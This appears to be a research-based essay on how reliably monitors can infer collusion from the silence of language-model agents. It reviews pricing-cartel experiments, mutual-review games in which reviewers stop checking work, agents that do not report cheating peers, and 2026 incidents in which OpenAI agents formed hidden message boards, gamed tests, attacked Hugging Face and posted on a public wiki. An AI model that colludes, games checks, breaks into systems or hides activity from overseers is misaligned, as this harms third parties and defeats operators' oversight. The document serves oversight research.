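The same language model can keep prices high or compete, depending on what information it receives and how it sets prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push the price close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and chose, every 25 periods, how often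 to charge each possible price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved toward the competitive level. The two arrangements differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### Sellers that can send messages

Sellers that can talk to each other often agree outright not to compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets with three to eight sellers, all paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". A monitor that can read such messages has little need to use the absence of price cuts as evidence of coordination.

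After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but whether it is depends on the price level, which Anthropic doesn't report. If sellers with identical costs competed fiercely, they would also charge the same price, at or just above 10.

Agents built on the same model can also make identical choices without coordinating. In a software project that Anthropic ran, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Matching prices are therefore weaker evidence of an agreement when the sellers share a model.

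*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares markets where sellers could message each other with markets where they could not. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. Sellers that could message each other kept asking for more than $90, whereas sellers without messages stopped doing so after the first ten rounds.

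Their actual trade prices differed much less, averaging $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Each average covers ten sessions, and the margins of error overlap. Sellers with messages also earned less in total, probably because their higher asking prices led to fewer trades.

The $90 benchmark is also questionable. Each agent could trade only one lot per round, so at any price between $80 and $100 there was a buyer for every seller. Cahyono, who later used the same market, points out that its sellers gain nothing by undercutting. The absence of price cuts in this market is therefore almost no evidence of collusion.

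A message from management raised prices more than the messaging channel did. When Agrawal and colleagues told sellers they would be "decommissioned" unless they kept healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. It stayed at about that level when the sellers also knew an overseer was reading their messages.

A LessWrong post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, reports explicit agreements in a smaller auction with three buyers and three sellers. The agents proposed minimum prices and took turns making the best trades, and one urged the others to "avoid undercutting". A separate language model, o3, read the records and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

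Those scores should be treated cautiously because they don't compare prices with a competitive benchmark. In games where sellers could message buyers but not each other, o3 gave the maximum score to a DeepSeek seller that had arranged a trade with a buyer to undercut the other sellers. That may break the auction's rules, but the seller was still competing with the others.

### Bidders and firms that hold back

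Bidders can hold back by not outbidding each other. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. If both bid the same amount below that, either could add a cent and win every time instead of half the time. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, creates the same pressure to bid higher, because a bidder that waits for a lower price risks losing the item.

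The wording of the instructions also affected the bids here. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value, so the winning bid averaged about 77% of that value. When the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, the winning bid averaged about 99% of the value. Each figure comes from 12 runs.

Firms with several products can avoid competing if each gives up a different one. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and each could make a different one more cheaply than the other firm. According to Lee's summary, each firm withdrew from the good that the other made more cheaply, without the two exchanging any messages.

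Withdrawing is suspicious only if staying would have been profitable. Suppose the price of a good is 100 minus the total quantity, and two firms have costs of 40 and 50 per unit. Under competition, the higher-cost firm should still produce about 13 units, and the price is about 63. If it produces nothing, the other firm can charge the monopoly price of 70. But if the higher-cost firm's cost were 70 or more, it couldn't make a profit against this rival and would produce nothing even under competition, so its absence would be no evidence of collusion.

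Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a similar market with Google's Gemini. Firms told to produce efficiently had completely divided the two products between them after two rounds, while firms told to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics had only partly divided them after five. Jain and Kiran don't say what independent firms would have produced, so some of this specialisation may have been ordinary competition. The difference in speed still suggests that businesslike wording can make firms divide a market sooner.

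### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter can test an explanation for missing undercutting by removing its supposed cause.

| Possible reason for not undercutting | Change that should bring undercutting back |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Reword them |
| Caution about changing a price | Make the current price less profitable |
| Imitation of textbook pricing | Offer the same payoffs in a task that doesn't look like pricing |
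| Shared model | Use different models |
| Slow exploration | Run the market for longer |
| Agreement through messages | Close the channel |

*Each change tests whether the reason is necessary. Several reasons may operate at once.*

The evidence is strongest for an effect of instructions, which appears with several models and in several kinds of market. In Garra's experiment, the two wordings led to average prices of 1.73 and 1.40 when the currency scale was fixed. Adding a warning that the market was under surveillance reduced the higher figure to 1.58. A monitor should read the agents' instructions before deciding how often to expect them to undercut, because an agent told not to risk its profitability may avoid undercutting for that reason alone.

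Caution seems the best explanation for the Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00, but it doesn't explain all the results. Garra also cut sellers' profits with a hidden penalty that grew as they overcharged. The sellers saw only that they were earning less, and the average price with the profitability wording fell from 1.73 to 1.51. The size of the effect is uncertain with seven runs per treatment, but these sellers were evidently still responding to their profits.

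None of these studies directly tested whether the agents imitate textbook pricing. Lee found the textbook terms "cooperate" or "coordinate" in about half of the notes by Gemini and Claude. These notes can't show whether the agents were imitating textbooks, because a model may use textbook terms to describe a price it set for another reason. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that writing about antitrust in the training data makes models more likely to collude.

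Sellers don't need to share a model to keep prices high, as the markets with Gemini and Claude show. Across all of Lee's markets, mixed groups earned 31% of the extra monopoly profit and single-model groups earned 40%, but the difference could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was far more competitive, but it also included the model most likely to undercut and one that kept changing its price. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies also divided markets about as much as identical pairs did. But different models were probably trained on many of the same texts, so mixing them doesn't rule out shared training in this broader sense.

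Adding a seller tests for collusion, whatever its cause. Garra added a third seller that chose prices at random around 1.47. This lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, and the two language-model sellers then charged 1.33 or 1.29 on average, depending on their instructions. The third seller may have disrupted a shared high price, or it may have taken enough customers to make the others react. Four identical Claude sellers, by contrast, kept prices high.

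Many of these sellers kept prices high with no channel for messages, which limits what a monitor can infer from high prices. In Lee's experiment, 17 of 20 Claude markets ended near the monopoly profit without any messages. Even if every group with a secret agreement did the same, the likelihood ratio for an agreement would be only 20/17, or about 1.2. For DeepSeek, 5 of 20 markets ended there, so the ratio could be as high as 4. A high price is much better evidence of a secret agreement among sellers that would normally undercut each other.

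### Fresh sellers that start too high

Replacing a seller with a fresh copy seems a good way to test whether an arrangement depends on that seller. Cahyono tried this in five two-seller markets with GPT-6-Luna, where the competitive price was again 1.47. In three markets, both sellers' prices settled in a range from the midpoint of the competitive and monopoly prices to 20% above the monopoly price. Prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price.

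Cahyono continued each of the three settled markets from the same point with both original sellers, with one replaced by a fresh seller, and with both replaced. Both sellers' prices stayed in the range in all 30 observed periods with the original pair, in 9 of 30 with one fresh seller, and in 1 of 30 with two.

The arrangement ended because the fresh sellers raised prices, opening near the highest price that the instructions said customers would pay, which was above the monopoly level. The replacements had seemed to break up a cartel, but prices rose, so Cahyono couldn't use these markets to tell collusion from habit. Before using such a replacement as a test, a monitor needs to know what a fresh agent does in that market when it has no one to collude with.

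## Language-model agents that do not object to each other's work

The mutual-review game is a better test than Cahyono's markets because fresh reviewers almost always object. Cahyono and Luo et al. both used the game to study how the objections disappear. Their results give a monitor rare measurements of how often agents with a known history stay silent.

### The rules of the game

Shi, Zhang and Yang designed the game in 2026. Its two agents, Alice and Bob, work on tasks such as checking whether a short Python function does what its specification says. Each can send messages of up to 200 characters, two per round in Cahyono's version and five in Luo and colleagues' version. Before accepting the other agent's work, a reviewer must read a complete log of that agent's tool calls. In Cahyono's version the log is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, so it never fits in the messages, and the expected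 reaction to any work is a rejection.

Each verdict that matches the true quality of the work earns both agents 10 points. Their instructions are to maximise their reward while complying with the rule about logs. After the verdicts, each agent learns whether it judged correctly and writes a private note, which it keeps for later rounds.

### How the objections fade

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p. Without the log, a reviewer can expect 10p points from accepting and 10(1 − p) from rejecting, so accepting scores higher on average whenever p is above one half. In Luo and colleagues' game, p was 0.87, so a reviewer that followed the rule learned in most rounds that its verdict had been wrong.

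An operator might try to fix this by penalising reviewers for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without the log still pays more if

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty needed to keep agents checking each other rises as they get better at their tasks. At p = 0.87 it has to exceed about 11, at 0.95 it has to exceed 36, and at 0.99 it has to exceed 196.

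Luo and colleagues followed ten pairs of agents running on Qwen3.6-27B. In the first round, no pair accepted each other's work. Six pairs did in the fourth round, and all ten did in the sixth. On average, an agent stopped rejecting its partner's work after the feedback had marked two of its rejections as wrong.

The private notes show how this happened. After such feedback, the agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time. After writing such a note, they accepted without the log in the next round 72% of the time, compared with 9% after other notes. Luo and colleagues identified these notes by keywords, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is large. Once an agent had accepted without the log and earned the points, it did so again in the next round 98% of the time.

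The reward only partly explains this behavior, because models with similar incentives acted very differently. In recordings released by the game's designers, pairs running on Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted each other's work in 85% of rounds, while pairs running on Gemma 4 31B did so in only 14%. The two models solved about the same share of their own tasks (83.5% and 86%). A monitor therefore needs a separate expected reaction rate for each model, and for early and late rounds.

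### Training reviewers to keep objecting

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that doesn't depend on lucky guesses. A reviewer without the full log loses a point for accepting and nothing for rejecting. A reviewer with the full log gains a point for a right verdict and loses a point for a wrong one. After 192 practice games of six rounds each, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. The agents' success at their own tasks barely changed.

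The trained agents still found out that most of their rejections had been wrong, but they drew a different conclusion. They wrote a relaxing note after 32% of these wrong rejections, and accepted only 9% of the time in the round after such a note. In a version of the game where the log could get through, they accepted 92% of the time once it arrived, the same as before training, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything.

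A trained reviewer's failure to object is much stronger evidence of collusion than an untrained reviewer's. Untrained agents accepted without the log in 72.5% of verdicts, so even if colluders always accept, one acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.725, or about 1.4. Trained agents did so in 5.5% of verdicts, which raises the limit to about 18. These rates come from the same game used for training, but the trained agents also resisted accepting without the log when the rule was reworded and when messages were longer or shorter.

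### What ends the silence once it has set in

Cahyono let 15 pairs of agents from each of three models play until both agents in a pair had accepted without the log in two rounds. Cahyono then saved the pair's history up to that point and resumed it several times, changing something different each time.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
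| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| An unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped, and a fresh copy replaced one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

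*Share of the following rounds in which both agents accepted without the log, as reported by Cahyono.*

The penalty should have made the agents reconsider accepting. If the other agent is right 87% of the time, as in Luo and colleagues' game, accepting now earns 8.7 − 10 = −1.3 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Most pairs still kept accepting. They had only four rounds to notice the change, but many agents had learned to accept in that many rounds.

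Wiping both agents' memories ended the silence in every pair. When only the past chat was deleted, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped accepting altogether, but Gemini pairs accepted in 45% of rounds and DeepSeek pairs in 100%.

The counts for a replaced partner are zero because the newcomer never accepted the other agent's work, although the agent that stayed usually kept accepting. If the reward continued, newcomers soon learned to accept as well. Within five rounds, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one newcomer had accepted each other's work twice, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new.

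Repairing the channel worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and made Bob's work faulty for three rounds. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. A reviewer that had been protecting its partner or had stopped paying attention should have accepted the faulty work. These agents had kept quiet because they couldn't get the evidence, and they objected once it was available.

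### A measured baseline and its limits

The partner replacements provide both rates needed for a likelihood ratio. With the reward off, fresh Gemini agents accepted unverified work in 0 of 73 verdicts. Their true rate is probably not exactly zero, but if it were above about 4%, 73 rejections in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The Gemini agents that were not replaced accepted unverified work in 56% of verdicts. An acceptance is therefore at least about 14 times (0.56/0.04) as likely from an agent with a history of mutual approval as from a fresh one.

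| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward off: agents that stayed | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward off: newcomers | 0 of 146 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 73 |
| Likelihood ratio of one acceptance | at least 36 | at least 25 | at least 14 |
| Reward on: agents that stayed | 75% | 99% | 81% |
| Reward on: agents in entirely fresh pairs | 31% | 79% | 22% |
| Likelihood ratio of one acceptance | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

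*Acceptance rates without the log from Cahyono. The ratios are calculated from them, using the highest newcomer rate that the zeros leave plausible.*

The lower half of the table matters more in practice because most working agents get some feedback. While the reward continues, fresh agents also learn to accept within a few rounds, and the ratio for DeepSeek falls to almost 1.

Even the ratio of 14 assumes that the 73 verdicts were independent, but they came from 15 histories, and Cahyono warns that rounds within a run are not independent. In the worst case, all the verdicts from one history count as a single observation. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, which lowers the ratio to about 3. With a base rate of 1%, an acceptance raises the probability to 3% at that ratio, compared with 12% at a ratio of 14.

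Repeated acceptances by the same agent cause a similar problem. Multiplying together the ratio of 14 for each of five acceptances gives more than 500,000, which is far too high when an agent that has accepted once nearly always accepts again. The first acceptance provides most of the evidence. Five acceptances from five separate pairs would be far stronger evidence than five in a row from one pair.

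Even a high likelihood ratio only distinguishes agents that have been through a particular history from agents that haven't. It doesn't show that they made an agreement. Nine of Cahyono's 45 pairs, five with Gemini and four with DeepSeek, had begun accepting after an explicit agreement in their chat. After the reward stopped without notice, those nine pairs accepted in every round, but so did the other 21 pairs running on the same two models. A pair's continued silence therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the two agents had agreed on anything.

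### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Reviewers in this game know that objecting is their job, but in larger teams an agent may keep quiet because it thinks dealing with a problem is somebody else's job. Psychologists who study why bystanders fail to help in emergencies call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and Srinivasan and colleagues apply the term to the teams of programmers whose sepsis program missed many patients.

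Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' records and classify what they did after seeing the program fail patients. Some tried to fix it, some said a particular colleague should, and some argued that it didn't need fixing. The researchers use the term *silent passthrough* for an agent that saw the harm but approved the work without doing any of these things, and such an agent would look just like an accomplice to an outside observer.

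Often, though, no agent had seen the harm. Averaged over the five models, an agent observed the sepsis program failing patients in 27% of the ordinary team runs. For the news recommender the figure was 7%, and with Mythos Preview it was zero. These figures may be somewhat low, because the classifying model had to support a yes with a quotation and answer no when in doubt. Still, in most runs there was probably no agent that could have objected.

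In the sepsis task, one programmer was named safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points across the models, slightly more than the advantage of a single agent over an ordinary team. The share rose by 79 points with Mythos Preview but did not rise with Claude Opus 4.1. In the news recommender, the average gain from naming a safety lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager made the results more reliable, with average gains of 32 points in the sepsis task and 8.5 in the recommender.

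Making every programmer personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap with single agents. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. We would expect this if each agent was leaving safety to the others.

Having a safety lead should also make silence easier to interpret. When no particular agent is responsible, one agent's failure to complain is almost worthless as evidence. Silence is more telling from a lead that has run the whole program and seen it fail, because the lead was responsible for objecting, much like a travel agency with a known duty to object under the *Eturas* rule.

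### How often agents report a colleague

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured how often the expected reaction occurred in a plain case of misconduct. Each team had three agents running on the same model, a scripted fourth member and a shared chat. Each agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so honest code couldn't pass all five. In 140 of the teams, the fourth member said in the chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this.

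About 30% of the 420 agents in those teams told the user about the cheating in their final report. Claude Opus 5.5 agents did so in 93% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents in 87%, but the rates for the other five models ranged from 0% to 20% and averaged about 6%.

Silence from a Claude Opus agent in this situation could therefore have a likelihood ratio of up to about 15. Silence from one of the other five models would on average have a ratio of at most 1.06, which makes it almost no evidence. Telling agents that an auditor was reading the chat made no reliable difference to how many reported (31% of those told, compared with 29% of the others).

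Some of the silent agents didn't know about the cheating, because only 332 of the 420 agents read the announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read it because they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. The two Claude models never cheated in this experiment, whereas the other five models cheated in most of their attempts. An agent that has just cheated can hardly denounce another for it without drawing attention to itself, so it has a reason to stay silent even without an agreement to do so. The experiment can't separate the effect of this motive from that of other differences between the models.

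A monitor watching only the team chat would have missed nearly all the objections. Agents in nine of the 140 teams posted anything there, and only two agents, both running on Claude Opus, told the cheating member to admit it. The agents' instructions forbade them to discuss their tasks with each other, which probably discouraged replies. The Claude agents objected in the report to the user instead.

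Reporting can also decline during training. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists that all received the same reward for the group's result. At several points in training, they placed groups of agents in three scenarios where something was wrong and the agents could report it to a human.

| Scenario | Early in training | Middle | End of training |
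|---|---|---|---|
| A chance to take control from a human committee | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Pressure from other agents to join a cyberattack | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |
| A request to sign a falsified safety report | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

*How often agents reported the problem, according to Zarov and colleagues. The first two rows give the share of groups in which any agent did, and the last row the share of individual engineers.*

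The agents didn't become more willing to take part. None of them seized control or joined the attack at any stage, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. In 97% to 100% of groups, at least one agent's reasoning still mentioned alerting the humans in charge about the attack, until the last part of training, when the share fell to 70%.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because nothing in their training rewarded it, but they didn't test this. In the falsified-report scenario, the reporting rate recovered, and its net change over training could be due to chance. The other two declines are too large to be due to chance. These declines show that agents can recognise wrongdoing, refuse to join in, and still tell nobody. A monitor who took the missing report as a sign of complicity would have been wrong about all of these groups.

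### Whether this is collusion

Some agents stay silent because they have agreed to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret advantage in a bluffing game where a player can challenge the previous player's claim. To get the advantage, an agent had to choose a partner, and the partner had to consent. They told the agents that the advantage was unfair to the other players, yet ten of the twelve models accepted it at least 98% of the time. One version of the advantage consisted of hints that told the partners not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff.

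If a player in such an alliance does not challenge its partner's obvious bluff, this is collusion by any definition, because both players consented and expected to gain, and the other players were harmed. Zeng and Rudzicz define collusion by its effects, so agents collude if they act in ways that benefit the members of their group and harm those outside it.

The mutual-review game only partly fits such a definition. The reviewers break a rule, both earn more points, and the operator loses the check it wanted. But it is hard to identify any coordination between them. Unlike a cartel member, a reviewer gives up no immediate gain by going along, because accepting earns it more whatever its partner does. Two reviewers would therefore reach the same outcome if each considered only its own points.

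Luo and colleagues have direct evidence on whether untrained agents trade favours. They paired an untrained agent with a trained one that nearly always rejected its work. If the untrained agent had been trading favours, it should have stopped accepting its partner's work. It still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference that could easily be chance.

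The agents also did not cover for each other. In a small side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that an honest "no" would take 10 points from the partner. Agents that had been accepting each other's work for multiple rounds answered all 60 questions truthfully. But the GPT-6-Luna agents never formed explicit agreements, and pairs that did might have behaved differently.

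Other results suggest that agents' verdicts depend partly on their partner. The remaining Gemini agents accepted in 100% of verdicts when paired with their old partner, but in only 56% when paired with a newcomer that kept rejecting them. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate fell from 88% to 73%. In the only round in which both of Luo and colleagues' trained agents accepted, one had earlier planned a bargain, to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", though perhaps only that agent had thought of it.

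Researchers have proposed milder terms. Cahyono describes the behaviour as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule at first, and as a problem only if it persists. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) uses the term *unintended collaboration* for agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, though each favour may be permitted by itself. The nine pairs that agreed in their chat to accept each other's work did collude, but "parallel rule-breaking" would be more accurate for reviewers that each relaxed the rule privately. Courts similarly distinguish parallel pricing from a conspiracy.

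The choice of word affects what an operator does next. An operator who suspects a conspiracy will want to separate the agents, but in Cahyono's experiment that left one agent still approving work it hadn't verified. If the operator instead suspects a rule the agents couldn't follow, they will look at the message limit. The harm to the operator is the same in both cases. In Luo and colleagues' game, the untrained reviewers accepted about four out of five pieces of faulty work without needing any agreement to do so.

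## What the 2026 agent incidents show about missing reports

The experiments on reporting used small groups of agents in situations that researchers had designed. In July 2026, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents broke the rules together for several days, and as far as anyone has found, none of them told a human. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They could read the agents' private reasoning, so they could look there for the reasons the agents stayed silent, which most monitors would have to guess.

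### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents on a shared server, and asked for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat.

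About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this.

Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of 533 agents on the board quickly took part in the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. All 533 had been on the board, among other agents that were cheating, for at least four hours before the attack began. An agent that read a few messages and left would not be counted, so the figure probably overstates how many would have joined on first contact.

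### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues had a language model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or the attack, or thought about doing so. The search returned ten hits, and three to six of them were genuine. In each genuine case, the agent briefly considered alerting a human and then did nothing.

In a smaller sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing reports. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

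The few agents that considered sending an alert gave two main reasons for not doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job. One noticed exposed passwords and decided they weren't its concern. Others saw no way to reach anybody. One recognised a serious security breach, asked itself whether it could notify someone, and answered "No user", since no person was present in its conversation.

The agents didn't look for a way to report, though, and at least one could have reached a person. It had gained access to an email account and asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent refused because the email would manipulate a real person from a system the agents had broken into, and the first agent dropped the idea. Reporting the attack from that account would also have been unauthorised, but the agents were already doing far worse things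 without authorisation.

That exchange shows that the agents could object to each other and an objection could work. Some also raised concerns on the board instead of with a human. After seeing a private key in some records, one agent posted a call for urgent containment there. In another case described by OpenAI, an agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It went ahead when another agent posted permission, treating the message as if it had come from someone entitled to authorise the attack.

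The agents were certainly colluding, but their silence toward humans looks more like passivity than concealment. Most apparently never thought about telling a human. Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. In one ambiguous case, an agent considered keeping a method off the board, perhaps because its use might lead humans to fix the weakness.

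### The agents that refused

Fewer than 10% of the 533 agents, or at most about 50, stayed out of the attack. We don't know how many of them refused on principle, because some agents on the board just kept working on their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it entirely. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away", without giving a count, and quotes two of them, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical".

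The agents that refused are the closest thing in the record to independent agents in the same position. They saw the same messages and judged them wrong, but they didn't tell a human either. If agents that refuse are as likely to stay silent as agents that join, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish them. The comparison rests on only a few known refusals, but it agrees with the training experiment by Zarov and colleagues, in which agents declined to join a cyberattack and still reported nothing.

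### How far to trust the record

One weakness of the search for alerts is that it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could themselves read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no lies from the model, but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

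The main finding would probably hold even if the search missed most of the agents that considered an alert. If it found only one in ten, the true number would be 30 to 60 out of 1,300, or less than 5%. A single alert that reached a human would matter more, but OpenAI traces its discovery of the attack to a security alarm on 19 July and doesn't mention a warning from an agent.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and nearly all their data come from 7 to 13 July. Agents had used earlier message boards since May, and their later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. An agent could have alerted someone before or after the week of 7 to 13 July without the alert appearing in the data. Most transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contain entries that agents had falsified. The known falsifications were small, obvious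 tests, but the investigators could have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. None of this gives a particular reason to doubt that reports were extremely rare.

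### Agents that never found the board

Knowing how often agents without access to the board report problems would help a monitor interpret the silence. The investigation's transcripts can't provide that rate, because they were selected by searching for use of the board. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of other agents in the same tests, but neither account covers what they reported.

Those agents would also be a poor comparison group without adjustment. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that never found the board therefore tended to have easier tasks or less time to look around. A fair comparison would use agents with the same unsolved tasks and budgets.

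Even then, an agent that had never seen the board couldn't report it, but it could report that its task seemed impossible. Agents on the board often told each other that their tasks seemed impossible, so an operator could check whether they told OpenAI this less often than agents working alone did.

The baseline for such reports was probably low as well, since OpenAI found that its models "rarely 'gave up'" on any of these tasks. It also describes two agents that misbehaved in training without any apparent help from others. In May, one had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, and spent a long time trying to get around the block. The other was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but broke into where the original was stored and copied it. It considered whether this raised a "grading integrity issue", then decided that it just needed to solve the task. OpenAI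 picked these cases because the agents had misbehaved, so we can't estimate a reporting rate from them, but they show that an agent can fail to report a problem even when it has no partner to protect.

### Would counting missing reports have exposed the board?

A monitor that didn't know about the board would have received no reports about it, whether or not the board existed. To count a report as missing, the monitor must know that an agent saw something it should have reported. If the monitor already knew that 700 agents had seen an attack, it would have little need for their silence as evidence.

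A monitor that knew about the attack, though, might want to use the agents' silence to judge whether they were working together. If colluders never reported, and independent agents reported as rarely as most of the models that Ozer and colleagues tested, a single failure to report would be almost no evidence of collusion.

Hundreds of silences could add up to strong evidence, depending on how often agents normally report. If the agents decided independently, 700 silences would give a likelihood ratio of about 2 at a reporting rate of 0.1%, but over 1,100 at a rate of 1%. Nobody has measured the rate for this research model.

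The agents didn't decide independently either. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same model, and they read each other's messages. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this model never reports anything in such a situation, whether or not the agents are colluding. Total silence then has a probability of at least 50% without collusion, so the likelihood ratio in favor of collusion can't exceed 2, whether the monitor observes 700 agents or 70,000.

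Training could make future silences more informative. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If 90% of agents came to report an impossible task, one agent's silence about such a task would have a likelihood ratio of up to 10. That would still not show whether the agent was colluding or the training had failed to teach it to report.

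### The people who saw the messages

OpenAI had direct evidence of the agents' communication weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When a more serious investigation began on 5 July, the leaders responsible for it didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

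These employees failed to raise an effective alarm, but there is no sign that they were protecting the agents. OpenAI attributes the failure to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. It has since made rules about who must respond and who can stop a run.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running during these tests. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Still, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about a "swarm" and about attacking a third party, which was far stronger evidence than their failure to report.

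### The German wiki

In early September 2026, four independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective described another message board. Their report was *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen (cited in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the report's count of 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers think the agents had a web research task and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. The agents found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they asked each other for answers.

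The details are less certain than in the Hugging Face case. Fortune (2026) reports over 15,000 edits in roughly two months, while *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* describes a six-week period. The posts carried 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these names themselves, so this isn't a reliable count of agents. The researchers also say there are gaps in what they know about the agents' actions.

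A public post doesn't show what an agent thought privately or told its operator at the end of its task. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, nearly all objections came in final reports, and an outsider reading only the wiki would miss any objections made that way. A lack of complaints on the wiki is therefore almost no evidence about whether the agents complained to OpenAI.

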